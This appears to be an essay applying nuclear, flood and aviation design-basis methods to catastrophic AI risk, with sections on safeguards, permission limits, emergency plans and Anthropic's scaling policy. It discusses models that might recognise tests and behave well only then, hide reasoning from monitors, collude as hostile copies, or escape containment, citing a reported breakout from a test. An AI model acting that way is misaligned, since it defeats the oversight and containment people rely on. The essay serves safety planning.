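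Sorting harms into classes can expose gaps between known risks, but it is unlikely to reveal a type of harm that nobody has discussed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the commonly discussed catastrophes along several dimensions and traces how each might come about. Earlier overviews that it cites use different main headings. One uses misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance, and another uses societal harms, misuse and loss of control.

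Engineers can bound the consequences of an accident without knowing all its possible causes, if every cause has to act through the same few quantities and those quantities have a maximum. Emergency cooling that can handle a severed pipe will work whether corrosion, a bad weld or a dropped crane broke the pipe. And whatever goes wrong in a reactor, the core contains only a limited amount of radioactive material.

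Some AI systems fit this description. For example, a hypothetical purchasing agent might be able to spend from one account holding $10,000 and do nothing else. The company couldn't lose more than $10,000 through that account, whether the cause was a programming error, a dishonest user or an aim the model picked up in training. The slow network link in the SL5 draft works the same way.

The approach fails when the damage happens outside the system. If a model gives someone the missing step in making a contagious pathogen, the useful information might fit on a page, so capping the length of the model's answers would achieve nothing. The size of the first outbreak doesn't limit the harm much either. If each infected person infects two others, 10 cases become about 10,000 after ten rounds of infection, and 100 cases reach that number only about three rounds sooner. The final toll depends mostly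 on the pathogen and on how well governments respond, neither of which the developer controls.

Loss of control poses a different problem. A developer can limit a model's access to money, networks and other computers, which bounds the damage for as long as the limits hold. But the developer also needs to bound the damage from a model that escapes those limits. OpenAI's model was in a test when it broke into Hugging Face. If a safety argument had assumed that the model would stay inside the test, its bound on the damage would not have held.

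Consequence bounding works for AI systems with narrow access and reliable barriers. For a general-purpose model with millions of users, it covers some harms but not the worst ones.

### A hazard that responds to its safeguards

A partial defence is worth less against human attackers than against earthquakes, because attackers can wait for a moment of weakness, such as the night shift. They can also search for gaps. Suppose a developer's filter blocks nine of the ten ways to get dangerous instructions out of a model. If users came across the ten ways at random, the filter would stop 90% of attempts. But a determined attacker will keep trying until the tenth way works, and may then publish it.

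Some AI safety researchers conclude that safety engineering is the wrong field to copy. An airliner has a huge number of parts that engineers can understand and test one by one. Accidents tend to come from unexpected combinations of faults, so the engineers' main job is to manage that complexity. An AI system has far fewer major components, but the most important one is a model that nobody understands well. The worst failures may also be deliberate, caused by a user or the model itself trying to get past the safeguards. A low failure rate in ordinary use is little evidence of how well the safeguards would withstand such attempts.

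This is a strong criticism of some reactor methods. Assuming that one piece of safety equipment fails is pessimistic when planning for accidents, but a saboteur could disable two. The criticism is less convincing against design-basis reasoning as a whole, because a design basis threat is used to plan for intelligent opponents.

The closest precedent for safeguards against a model that might turn against its developer is protection against insiders. A bank can't stop its tellers from handling money, so it limits what each of them can do and checks their work. An AI developer has some advantages over the bank, because it can record everything a model does, present the model with fake opportunities to misbehave, and retrain the model if it takes them.

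But insider controls usually assume that most insiders are honest. If 1% of a company's programmers are saboteurs and a randomly chosen colleague reviews each change, the chance that both people are saboteurs is about 1 in 10,000. If the programmer and the reviewer are instead copies of one model that has a 1% chance of being hostile, the chance that both are hostile is still 1 in 100, because the copies share the same aims. Duplicate safety devices at a reactor have the same weakness.

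Security engineers are also used to opponents who improve slowly, whereas attackers' AI tools can improve with every product release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 leading systems over two years, describes the pace of development as extraordinary. Some of those releases come from the very company defending itself, whereas a nuclear plant's owner doesn't supply potential attackers with better weapons.

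Carpenter and colleagues had the same problem with their own model, which treats catastrophes as independent events. They conceded that real ones are more likely to cluster, since several attacks may follow the discovery of one new exploit. Clustering makes a period without catastrophes less reassuring. If an event happens once a century on average and each occurrence is independent, there is a 67% chance of seeing none in 40 years. If the events arrive in bursts of five, with the same average, that chance rises to 92%. The longer quiet periods would make a defender feel safer, even though the attacks would eventually come five at a time.

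They also admitted that a misaligned model might choose harms that people haven't imagined and prepared for. They suggested keeping some scenarios private, because publishing the whole list would help the model as well as its overseers. The NRC likewise withholds details of the attackers that nuclear plants must defend against. But outsiders can't check scenarios that are kept private.

The opponent may also affect the evidence of its own failures. The engineer writing for MIRI distinguished evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare that the driver discovers only when it is needed. Developers look for hidden failures in a model by giving it chances to deceive them. If they then train the model to pass those tests, it may learn to be honest, or it may learn to recognise a test. Inspecting a refinery valve for hidden faults, such as sticking, doesn't carry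 this risk because the valve can't learn to behave differently during inspections.

A developer can still choose a worst credible opponent, but that choice goes out of date quickly, and the developer may not be able to trust its tests of whether the defences work. Human attackers mostly cause the first problem, while a strategic model could cause both.

### Safeguards that change with the model

A sea wall is separate from the sea, but many AI safeguards are part of the model they are meant to restrain. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, so they have to train those refusals again in each new model. Other safeguards depend on how the model behaves. For example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is useful only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters.

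Changes from one model to the next can reduce the hazard. British government testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. The testers still found a way around every system's safeguards, and protection varied between companies.

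By contrast, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that help people catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. A new model could therefore be harder for criminals to misuse but also harder for its developer to monitor, and a single rating for the strength of its safeguards would hide that difference.

Safeguards outside the model are steadier, though not completely independent of it. In the earlier example of a slow network link, copying 2 terabytes of weights took about six months. If a later model did the same work with weights a tenth of the size, copying them would take less than three weeks, so the same link would provide much less protection.

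Nuclear operators have a milder version of this problem, which they handle through periodic reviews. An AI developer could treat each new model as a major modification and retest every safeguard before release. This would be expensive, but it is an ordinary engineering burden. A developer that accepts it can still have a design envelope, as long as the developer specifies which model the envelope applies to.

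### Where the data are plentiful

None of the four claims applies equally to every harm. Software flaws have a large record, because researchers give each publicly disclosed flaw a number in a shared catalogue called CVE. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. CVE.ICU, a separate tracker, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws.

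More recorded flaws do not necessarily mean more danger, because most of them were presumably in the software already, and finding them lets someone fix them. VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported the firm's view that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

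Defenders have to deal with the number of exploited flaws, which is rising even though the share of flaws that are exploited is steady at 1.4%. At that rate, the 2025 total implies about 670 exploited flaws and the 2026 total about 1,400, so the steady share does not provide the stable hazard that a design basis needs.

Google's figures also show a rise, although its count of exploited flaws is much smaller, presumably because it uses a narrower definition. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reported that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 11 to about 18, far more than chance would explain. The underlying study, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation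 Trends in the AI Era* (2026), found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover flaws and which types they find.

A hypothetical security team has to respond to every exploited flaw on Google's list. At the end of 2025, it takes the year's monthly average and adds enough margin to cover 95% of months, so it prepares for 16 flaws a month. In 2026, the average month exceeds that. The team's design basis fails within a year, despite good data and a sensible method, because the hazard was not stationary.

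But the team would have noticed within months and could have hired more people. Good data made the change visible, though they did not make the hazard stable. The data also show which flaws matter. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) advised security teams deciding what to fix first to consider whether attackers are using a flaw and what it exposes, as well as its severity score. Nobody can use data like these to correct a ranking of engineered pandemics.

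| Harm | Past cases | Can a developer bound the damage? | How would people notice the hazard growing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaws | Hundreds or more a year | Partly, by limiting what each system can reach | Monthly counts |
| Engineered pandemic made with AI | None | Hardly, because infections multiply | Indirect signs, such as laboratory trials with novices |
| Loss of control of a model | Small incidents, no catastrophe | Only while the limits on its access hold | More or worse incidents, unless the model conceals them |

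A developer can therefore use data to set a design basis for ordinary cyberattacks, and can revise it often. But it has to rely on judgement for pandemics and loss of control, and may get no clear warning that its judgement was wrong.

The lack of a frequency record is the least damaging of the four claims. It rules out targets such as one failure in 10,000 years, but regulators have long set design bases without such targets. The claim that nobody can list the outcomes is wrong for a closed system with firm limits but holds for general-purpose models, whose worst harms happen outside the system. The fact that safeguards keep changing mostly adds to the cost, provided that the developer can trust its tests. The hazard's ability to respond is the most serious objection, because the developer could not trust its tests if a model behaved well only when it recognised one. The developer could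 then retest every safeguard on every model and still not know whether its envelope held.

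## How can a design basis be set for a hazard that keeps changing?

Water engineers faced this question before AI developers did. They size dams, dikes and storm drains from records of past floods, but climate change has altered the hazard since the older records were made. They have argued since 2008 about what to do instead and haven't reached agreement. AI developers can still learn from the debate what they would need to know to calculate a design basis, and what they could do without that knowledge.

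### The argument among hydrologists

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of “Stationarity is Dead”*, defended the claim that planners can no longer assume that river flows keep the same probabilities, because global warming changes rainfall, snowpack, evaporation and atmospheric circulation. Most of them had first made this claim in *Science* seven years earlier. Hydrologists had long adjusted their estimates for local changes, such as a new dam or a growing city, using methods that they could test on other rivers. They cannot test methods of adjusting for climate change in the same way, because it affects every river at once.

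The critics accepted that rivers change. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) argued in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* that stationarity is a property of models, and that a model is nonstationary only if its probabilities change over time according to a definite rule. They wanted hydrologists to derive that rule by understanding what causes the change, then check it against data not used to build the model.

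They illustrated the danger with 1,000 computer-generated values, of which the first 150 represented the observed past. These include a large jump and, later, a smaller drop. A statistician following common practice would split them into three periods with different averages, but the process that generated them was stationary and tended to stay high or low for long stretches. This mistake leads engineers to underestimate the risk, because a model with a built-in trend attributes less of the past variation to chance, which makes its forecasts look more certain than they should.

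In *Stationarity is undead*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) re-examined three published case studies of American rivers and creeks, adding confidence intervals to the original estimates. They pointed out that a model of a changing hazard has to hold for the whole future life of a structure. If analysts can't identify a well-defined mechanism behind the change, their choice of trend adds another source of error, and the result may be no more accurate than a stationary model with error bars that don't understate its uncertainty.

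Milly and colleagues agreed that river records alone could not establish the trend, but they based their case on thermodynamics. They asked whether planners should ignore a change just because it is hard to quantify. A real trend can be present for years before a statistical test detects it, and engineers build dams to last for decades. They also pointed out that the critics' advice, to keep a stationary model but allow for more uncertainty, itself assumes a kind of nonstationarity, because it gives the future a wider range of outcomes than the past. But they admitted that nobody had found a suitable replacement for the assumption of stationarity.

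Both sides would use a changing model where they understood the cause of the change, so they were closer than their titles suggest. British practice roughly fits this. According to *Rapid evidence assessment of non stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, engineers there routinely treated rainfall, river flows, waves and storm surges as stationary. They made an exception for mean sea level, where the cause of the change is probably best understood.

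American practice is moving further, but with setbacks. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, is replacing its national rainfall atlas with one that no longer assumes rainfall patterns stay constant. Its website describes two volumes, one for present-day rainfall and one with projections to 2100. But according to slides by NOAA (2025), the full release would contain only the present-day volume, and the Daily Herald reported that work on the projections had stopped for months after the Commerce Secretary ordered a review. Without the projections, an engineer could account for past changes in rainfall but would have no official estimate of rainfall over a new drain's working life.

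AI developers are in a worse position than either camp of hydrologists. They know some causes of the change, such as more computation and better algorithms, but they have no equivalent of thermodynamics to connect those causes to the chance that a safeguard fails. By Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's test, a trend fitted to past AI incidents would not justify much confidence. The critics' alternative, a stationary model with wide error bars, requires a longer record than AI has.

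### Fixing the risk for a whole service life

Engineers traditionally describe a flood by how often it comes, as in "the 100-year flood". *Design Life Level* (Rootzén and Katz, 2013) proposes that engineers instead specify the years during which a structure will be in service and the acceptable chance of at least one failure in that time. The design life level is the water level that has that chance of being exceeded during those years.

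They used the example of an imaginary dike where the typical size and the variability of the year's highest flood both rise each year by 0.2% of their 2015 values.

| Years in service | Dike height for a 5% chance of flooding | Dike height for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Any 50 years, if the climate stayed as in 2015 | 10.9 m | 14.4 m |
| 2015–2064, with the trend | 11.5 m | 15.2 m |
| 2065–2114, with the trend | 12.6 m | 16.6 m |

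Two identical dikes therefore carry different risks if one enters service 50 years later. Return periods can't express this properly because they depend on what happens after a dike's design life. The average wait for a flood above 11.5 metres is 251 years if the trend continues forever and 788 years if it stops after 2064. But the risk up to 2064, when the dike's design life ends, is the same in both cases.

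The mathematics is a small extension of the formula for a constant probability. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance of an exceedance in period *i*. If the periods are independent, the chance of at least one exceedance in *n* periods is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), or 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ).

Suppose a developer's safeguards have a 1% chance of being exposed to a hazard beyond their design envelope during the first generation of a model, and the developer keeps the same safeguards for six generations.

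| Generation | Total chance so far, if it stays at 1% each time | Chance in this generation, if it doubles each time | Total chance so far, if it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 4% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 8% | 14% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 16% | 28% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 32% | 51% |

After two generations the totals differ by only one percentage point, so a developer looking back then could hardly tell which case it was in. By the sixth generation, one total is almost nine times the other. If the chance grew by half each time instead of doubling, the total after six generations would be 19%. To keep the total at 5.9% despite the doubling, the developer would have to start with a chance of about 0.1%, a tenth of the original.

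The independence assumption is doubtful because successive models share training methods and often safeguards. If the failures overlapped completely, the total chance of failure would equal the chance in the worst generation, which is 1% in the constant case and 32% in the doubling case. The growth in the hazard matters much more than whether the failures are independent.

Nobody knows these probabilities for AI, or how fast they are growing. Even hydrologists with decades of data struggle to estimate them. Rootzén and Katz had 75 years of rainfall records for Manjimup, a town in Western Australia, and estimated a design life level of 121 millimetres in a day, with a standard error of 36 millimetres. They warned that a straight trend and a curved one may look almost the same in the existing records and then diverge, as projections of AI capabilities do when one assumes a doubling time of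 seven months and the other four.

Risk over the whole service life is still worth considering. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a similar standard from aviation, which requires that some failures are "not anticipated to occur in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type". A developer that judges each model separately may accept a small risk many times without deciding whether the total is acceptable.

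Rootzén and Katz also advised engineers on what to do when a trend is too uncertain to use in calculations: plan from the start for later modifications, aim for a smaller risk when they trust the model less, and revise their estimates regularly. Milly and colleagues suggested testing a system against extreme scenarios without giving them probabilities. AI developers can do all of this, and they can also narrow what they promise so that they have less to forecast.

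### Envelopes that expire

A developer could avoid forecasting six generations by issuing a design envelope that covers one model for a limited term, then writing a new one for the next model. The model's weights stay the same during the term, but attackers get better tools and users write better software for directing the model. The margin has to cover only the changes expected before the envelope expires. If the length of task that attackers' AI tools can complete doubles every four months, a one-year envelope has to allow for tasks eight times as long, and a three-month envelope for tasks about 1.7 times as long.

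The envelope would have to specify the exact version of the model and its safeguards, the attackers and tools the developer assumed, and an expiry date. It would also have to list the events that would end it early. These should probably include connecting the model to a new tool and the release of an open-weight model that gives attackers abilities the developer had assumed they lacked.

A design basis with an expiry date also has to specify what happens on that date. The date has no effect if the model stays on sale unchanged while a review is late. A developer could commit in advance to removing the model's riskier tools on that date and restoring them only when the review is complete. This would give the developer a reason to avoid delays, which would otherwise harm only the public.

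The team that wants to sell a model has an incentive to conclude that the old design basis still holds, so someone else should be able to refuse to renew it. Nuclear operators have to satisfy a regulator. Anthropic's regular risk reports are perhaps the nearest equivalent for AI, and METR's reviews of them show that outsiders can do useful checking, although METR had no power to withdraw a model.

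Frequent renewal also takes a lot of work. Bloomfield and Rushby expected that developers would often have to update their assurance cases, which are a broader version of safety cases. They had worked on a project in ARCOS, an American military research programme on automating certification. The project's software fed new test results and other evidence into the tools engineers use to build assurance cases. Some of the tools were still immature, but Bloomfield and Rushby thought the programme had shown that much more automation was feasible. They also mentioned a Japanese approach that might lead safety-case writers to explain how they would detect and adapt to a change.

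Automation can speed up testing and paperwork, but it is less likely to help a reviewer notice that the list of hazards is out of date.

A less obvious weakness of expiring envelopes is that the total risk can keep growing even when every renewal is reasonable. In the constant case above, six reviewers could each approve a 1% risk for one generation, for a total of 5.9%. Keeping the total to 5% would require limiting each generation to 0.85%, a level no one can measure. A developer can at least publish the old envelope beside the new one, so that reviewers can see how much margin it has given up since the first envelope.

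Renewal also gives a developer a regular opportunity to loosen its standards. Anthropic rewrote its automated research threshold, and outsiders still can't easily tell how much of the change corrected the threshold and how much relaxed it. A rule keeping the old limits in force until an independent reviewer accepts the new ones would help.

### Limits on what the model can reach

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari made an exception for changes that people plan and control. Engineers planning a dam can predict its effect on the river, so they are justified in using a model that changes when the dam opens. AI developers have a lot of this kind of control. A company can decide which accounts, tools and networks its next model will have access to, even though it can't predict what the model will be able to do.

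Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent can read orders and issue refunds from one account, up to $200 per order and $5,000 a day. It has no other network connection. A separate program enforces these limits. If the shop switches to a more capable model, the limits stay the same, and the most the shop can lose through that account is still $5,000 a day.

A full specification would list every file, account, command and network address the model may use, and forbid everything else. It would cap the amounts, the length of each run and the number of copies running at once. It should also name the people who can change the list, and the model should not be able to act on their behalf.

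The separate program is one of the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommended, which they thought appropriate for tasks whose results are hard to produce but easier to check. Refunds fit this description well because deciding whether a customer deserves one takes judgement, but a few lines of code can check that the amount is below $200. A guard can't easily check a long legal opinion or new software this way, so guards become less effective as the work gets more complex.

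Some limits also support a stronger kind of safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby gave the example of people who fear that a civil reactor could explode like a nuclear bomb. Engineers can answer that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material. This is much stronger than admitting that there is enough and calculating that a meltdown would be very unlikely to bring it together in the wrong way. Similarly, an owner can be more confident that an agent won't overspend if it has no payment credentials than if it has them and has learned in training not to overspend.

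An ordinary security engineer can check these limits by reading the configuration and trying to get around it. The engineer doesn't have to understand how the model works inside or estimate its abilities, so a customer, insurer or regulator could hire someone to do it. This is a big advantage over capability thresholds, which even specialists find hard to test.

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can both read customers' records and post public replies can publish the records. With 30 tools there are 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three, and an inspector who approves the tools one at a time will miss the dangerous combinations. People can also extend an agent's reach unintentionally. If an agent can write code but not run it, and an employee runs whatever it writes, the agent in effect has the employee's permissions.

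The barriers are software, and models are getting better at finding flaws in software. Capability therefore still matters even with a list of permissions, as OpenAI found in 2026 when its model broke out of a test. The list does narrow what a developer has to forecast, from everything a future model might do to whether it could get through a particular barrier. That is still difficult, but engineers can strengthen a barrier and attack it themselves before relying on it.

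Each new permission makes an agent more useful, so customers will also want the limits loosened, and the list of permissions will probably grow. A developer should treat each addition as a change to the envelope and check the new combinations of permissions it creates.

### Limits on the conditions of use

Carmakers limit the conditions under which an automated vehicle may drive itself, which they call its operational design domain. A shuttle bus's domain might be one route, in daylight, on dry roads, at up to 40 kilometres an hour. The manufacturer has to show that the bus is safe under those conditions, and the bus has to stop safely or hand over to a driver when it leaves them.

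Bloomfield and Rushby treat these domains, combined with work on the safety of a vehicle's intended functions, as an example of a viability domain, a region of operation in which a system stays safe. The safe ranges that a reactor's protection system enforces are another example.

For an AI product, the specification would cover who may use it, for which tasks, with what inputs and under whose supervision. A hospital might use a model only to summarise its own discharge letters, in English, with a doctor reading every summary before it goes out. If the software has no box for typing questions, a user can't directly ask it how to make a nerve agent. The hospital can also test the system on letters very similar to those it will receive. These tests would be far more informative than tests of a general chatbot, though they still wouldn't yield a failure rate to compare with an aircraft's.

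The model's developer can't write this envelope alone, because the hazards depend on where people use the model. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, American regulators certify aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and examine software only as part of a specific aircraft. By the same logic, the hospital or its supplier would have to analyse the hazards and check the conditions of use, relying on the developer for some general claims about the model. Bloomfield and Rushby asked which general claims would most help companies that build products with such models, but didn't settle the question. Until someone does, each side may assume the other has dealt with a hazard.

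A domain also has to consist of conditions that the system can detect, as a bus can detect rain. "Legitimate research only" is a poor boundary for an AI model because the model can't reliably detect whether a person who claims to be a toxicologist is telling the truth. A developer could, however, check the person's identity and employer before granting access.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 fall outside its domain. A monitor that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so more than 99% of the requests it flags will be legitimate. The operator will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, which would let more real violations through.

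For a general chatbot, the intended domain includes almost any question in any language, so stating it excludes very little.

This approach therefore works best for narrow products, which may become more common. Bloomfield and Rushby thought frontier models had become capable enough for companies to choose them over custom-built systems in narrow applications. A developer could restrict the same model's tools lightly in a well-defined product and much more heavily in a general chatbot.

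### When the developer no longer controls the model

All of these methods assume that the developer still controls the model. If the developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, an expiry date won't stop anyone from running a copy. Whoever runs the copy chooses its tools and decides whether to monitor its use. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model may set careful limits of its own, but a criminal won't.

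The design life of a published model also has no end, so the total risk depends on whether the yearly risk eventually falls. If the chance that the hazard exceeds the design basis stays at 1% per generation, the chance that this happens at least once passes 50% after 69 generations. If the 1% chance halves with each generation, the total never rises above about 2%, however long people keep using the model.

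It is unclear whether a model becomes more or less dangerous as it ages. An old model adds little danger once better ones are freely available, and defenders have time to prepare for what it can do. But users can also train it further and connect it to tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it. And if an old model becomes harmless only because criminals have switched to a newer one, the public is no safer.

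A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to set its envelope for the best tools and most skilled users it expects over several years. After publication, it can rely only on properties of the weights. For example, it might leave dangerous biology out of the training data so that the model lacks that information, just as a reactor core lacks the material for a bomb. That argument is weaker for a model than for a reactor, because anyone with a copy can train it on the missing data without the developer knowing.

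## What should happen when a model or an attacker exceeds the design envelope?

A design envelope can fail before its expiry date. Attackers may get a better tool than the developer assumed, a model may be more capable than its tests suggested, or an engineer may leave open a network connection that everyone believed was closed. Nuclear regulators have the same problem with floods and fires. After the Fukushima tsunami, which was more than twice as high as the plant was designed to withstand, they began to require much more detailed plans for conditions outside the design basis.

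### Planning for lost functions

Nuclear engineers sort events by how often they expect them to occur at a single reactor (Liu, 2025, *Strategies for Nuclear Structures Under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events*).

| Class of event | Expected frequency for one reactor |
|---|---|
| Anticipated occurrences | More than once in 100 years |
| Design basis accidents | Between once in 100 and once in 100,000 years |
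| Accidents beyond the design basis | Less than once in 100,000 years |

According to Liu, Fukushima prompted regulators to add a category of accidents called design extension conditions. These are worse than the design basis, but designers must still plan for them. Engineers may use looser acceptance criteria for them than for design basis accidents. In some, the fuel has melted, and the aim is to keep the radioactive material inside the building. The category excludes a few conditions that engineers have "practically eliminated", meaning they have shown them to be physically impossible or extremely unlikely.

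Engineers also look for cliff edges, where slightly worse conditions cause total failure. In the stress tests that European regulators ordered after Fukushima, operators assumed larger and larger floods and earthquakes until something essential failed. At Fukushima Daiichi, a 9-metre flood would have disabled the seawater pumps, but an 11-metre flood would also have entered the main buildings, which housed most of the generators and switchboards. Such tests can reveal cheap improvements, such as a watertight door that raises the cliff edge by several metres.

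The main American rule is *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* (10 CFR 50.155), which the NRC issued in 2019 to make its post-Fukushima orders permanent. Operators must assume that a natural event, of unspecified kind and size, has cut off all alternating-current power and the normal supply of cooling water, and show how they would keep the reactor core and spent fuel cool and the containment working. Plants typically start with batteries and other installed equipment, then connect portable pumps and generators stored on site. If those aren't enough, two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, can send more. The rule also covers fires and explosions that destroy large areas of a plant, a concern that dates from 11 September 2001.

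This approach avoids much of the difficulty of listing events, because a crew can connect a portable pump without knowing why the installed one failed. AI developers can likewise list the functions they depend on, such as isolating test systems, monitoring models, filtering out misuse and keeping control of the weights. A developer could assume that each function has failed and work out how it would respond.

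The American rule requires operators to protect emergency equipment only against natural events as large as those in the plant's design basis, so a flood that exceeds the design basis might also destroy the portable pumps. An earlier draft would have required protection against the larger hazards that operators calculated after Fukushima. The commissioners voted three to two to remove this requirement and left those hazards to plant-by-plant reviews. An AI developer could easily make a similar mistake by running its emergency shutdown controls on a network that an escaped model could take over.

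### Resilience within and beyond the design basis

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguished resilience to the events and threats in the design basis from resilience to anything beyond it, including threats that people knew about but dismissed as incredible and threats that nobody had thought of. Engineers can often achieve the first type with spare parts and fault tolerance. Bloomfield and Rushby considered the second a much harder problem.

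The two types can also conflict. A system with more variety, connections and spare resources may cope better with surprises, but it may also be more expensive and perform worse in the conditions it was designed for. For example, an AI company could keep an older model ready to replace its newest one, but it would pay for this every day and benefit only on the rare occasions when it had to withdraw the new model.

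Bloomfield and Rushby also described a four-state model that engineers use to plan for failure. A system can be working properly, in error, stopped in a safe state with little loss, or failed with serious loss. Engineers try to prevent errors, correct any that occur before they spread, stop the system safely if they can't correct them, and recover from a serious loss if the system doesn't stop safely. Bloomfield and Rushby urged AI developers to plan for all four steps, not only prevention.

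AI has an advantage over nuclear power after shutdown. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat long after the reactor stops, so Fukushima's operators still needed power and water to cool reactors that had already shut down. A model running on its developer's computers does nothing once the developer turns it off. But the developer still has to deal with customers who depend on the model, any copies outside its control, and whatever the model has already changed on other people's systems.

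### What a plan for AI would contain

An AI developer's plan needs a trigger, a way to detect it, a response fixed in advance, someone with authority to act, and a fallback state. For example, a company would need such a plan if it tested coding agents on a network that should have no internet connection.

The trigger could be any traffic between the test network and the internet. This trigger is better than "an agent behaves dangerously" because staff could spend hours arguing about what counts as dangerous while the agent kept working.

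The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 shows how detection can go wrong. The operators saw a high water level in one part of the cooling system, concluded that the reactor core was covered, and stopped pumping in water. In fact, a valve had stuck open and the core was drying out. According to Liu, more than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve in the same line. An AI company would make a similar inference if it assumed that its network was closed because the agents seemed to behave normally. It could instead test the barrier directly, with a simple program that tries to reach an outside address every minute and sounds an alarm if it succeeds.

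When the alarm sounds, the company cuts the connection, suspends every agent on the network, cancels their passwords, saves the logs and warns the owners of any outside systems the agents reached. Most of these steps are easy to take and can be reversed, so a false alarm wastes a day's work at most. People are much more likely to follow a plan when the first step isn't very disruptive.

The duty engineer must be allowed to do all this without asking an executive, so that the outcome doesn't depend on whether the person in charge is willing to defy the head office. On 12 March 2011, Masao Yoshida, the manager of the Fukushima plant, was pumping seawater into a reactor to cool it, although the salt would ruin the reactor. A TEPCO executive told him to stop because the prime minister's office had not yet approved. Yoshida pretended to obey and kept pumping.

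The fallback is a state the company can stay in for weeks while it investigates. The company might run an older model with fewer permissions, on a network that a different team has checked.

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 contains some of these parts, but it mainly deals with decisions that take weeks or months.

| Part of the plan | American nuclear rule | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
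| Trigger | Loss of all AC power and of normal cooling water | Capability thresholds; a commitment to delay also depends on competitors |
| Detection | Plant instruments, including remote readings of the spent fuel pool | Tests and judgement, with a risk report every three to six months |
| Response | Installed, then portable, then off-site equipment | Maintain existing protections; at the automated research threshold, carry out security, logging and testing projects |
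| Authority | Trained plant staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with board and trust approval in some cases |
| Fallback | A cooled core and working containment for as long as necessary | None specified |

Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway. This check is useful because the argument is tempting. But Anthropic's policy does not identify who can disconnect a misbehaving model in the middle of the night, and a company needs to put that in writing somewhere.

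### From a promise to pause to promises about competitors

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a simpler policy of pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described this as a binary trigger and quoted a board member who said the company no longer wanted to tie itself "to the mast".

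The promise had always had exceptions, which GovAI traced through the policy's footnotes. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk. GovAI noted that many people thought the promise was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

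GovAI gave reasons for and against dropping the promise to pause. A pause would have been a costly and therefore credible signal that the danger was serious, and breaking the promise would have attracted public scrutiny. The public is unlikely to react the same way if the company admits to high risk in a report while justifying a release. But the promise also gave the company an incentive to conclude that its models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force it to stop. GovAI was critical at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep.

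Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took a stricter view. He wanted companies to honour a threshold even when they believed a particular crossing shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make exceptions. These "if-then" commitments were meant to settle the response before anyone had a stake in avoiding it.

Both arguments are right about incentives, which is a reason not to make a pause the only response. If crossing a threshold means losing months of revenue, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it are under great pressure to decide that it hasn't. If crossing it first means more monitoring, then narrower access, and a pause only when those prove insufficient, they will find it easier to admit a crossing early. The nuclear sequence of installed, portable and off-site equipment has the same advantage, because operators can connect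 a pump without first declaring a catastrophe.

Anthropic's replacement commitments depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model | What Anthropic has committed to do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
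| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' protection, and delay until it does |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |
| The evidence about competitors is unclear | Use its best judgement |

Anthropic has also made a general commitment to try hard to match any competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, though this does not necessarily involve a delay. It said it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

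The situation in the third row is probably the most dangerous for the public, and Anthropic has promised the least for it. The company's reason is that if it stopped while a careless competitor continued, the competitor would set the pace and Anthropic would lose influence over safety. But a nuclear operator would not be excused from keeping pumps on site because the plant next door had none. Anthropic could promise some limited responses, such as suspending its riskiest internal uses for a fixed time, without giving up its position.

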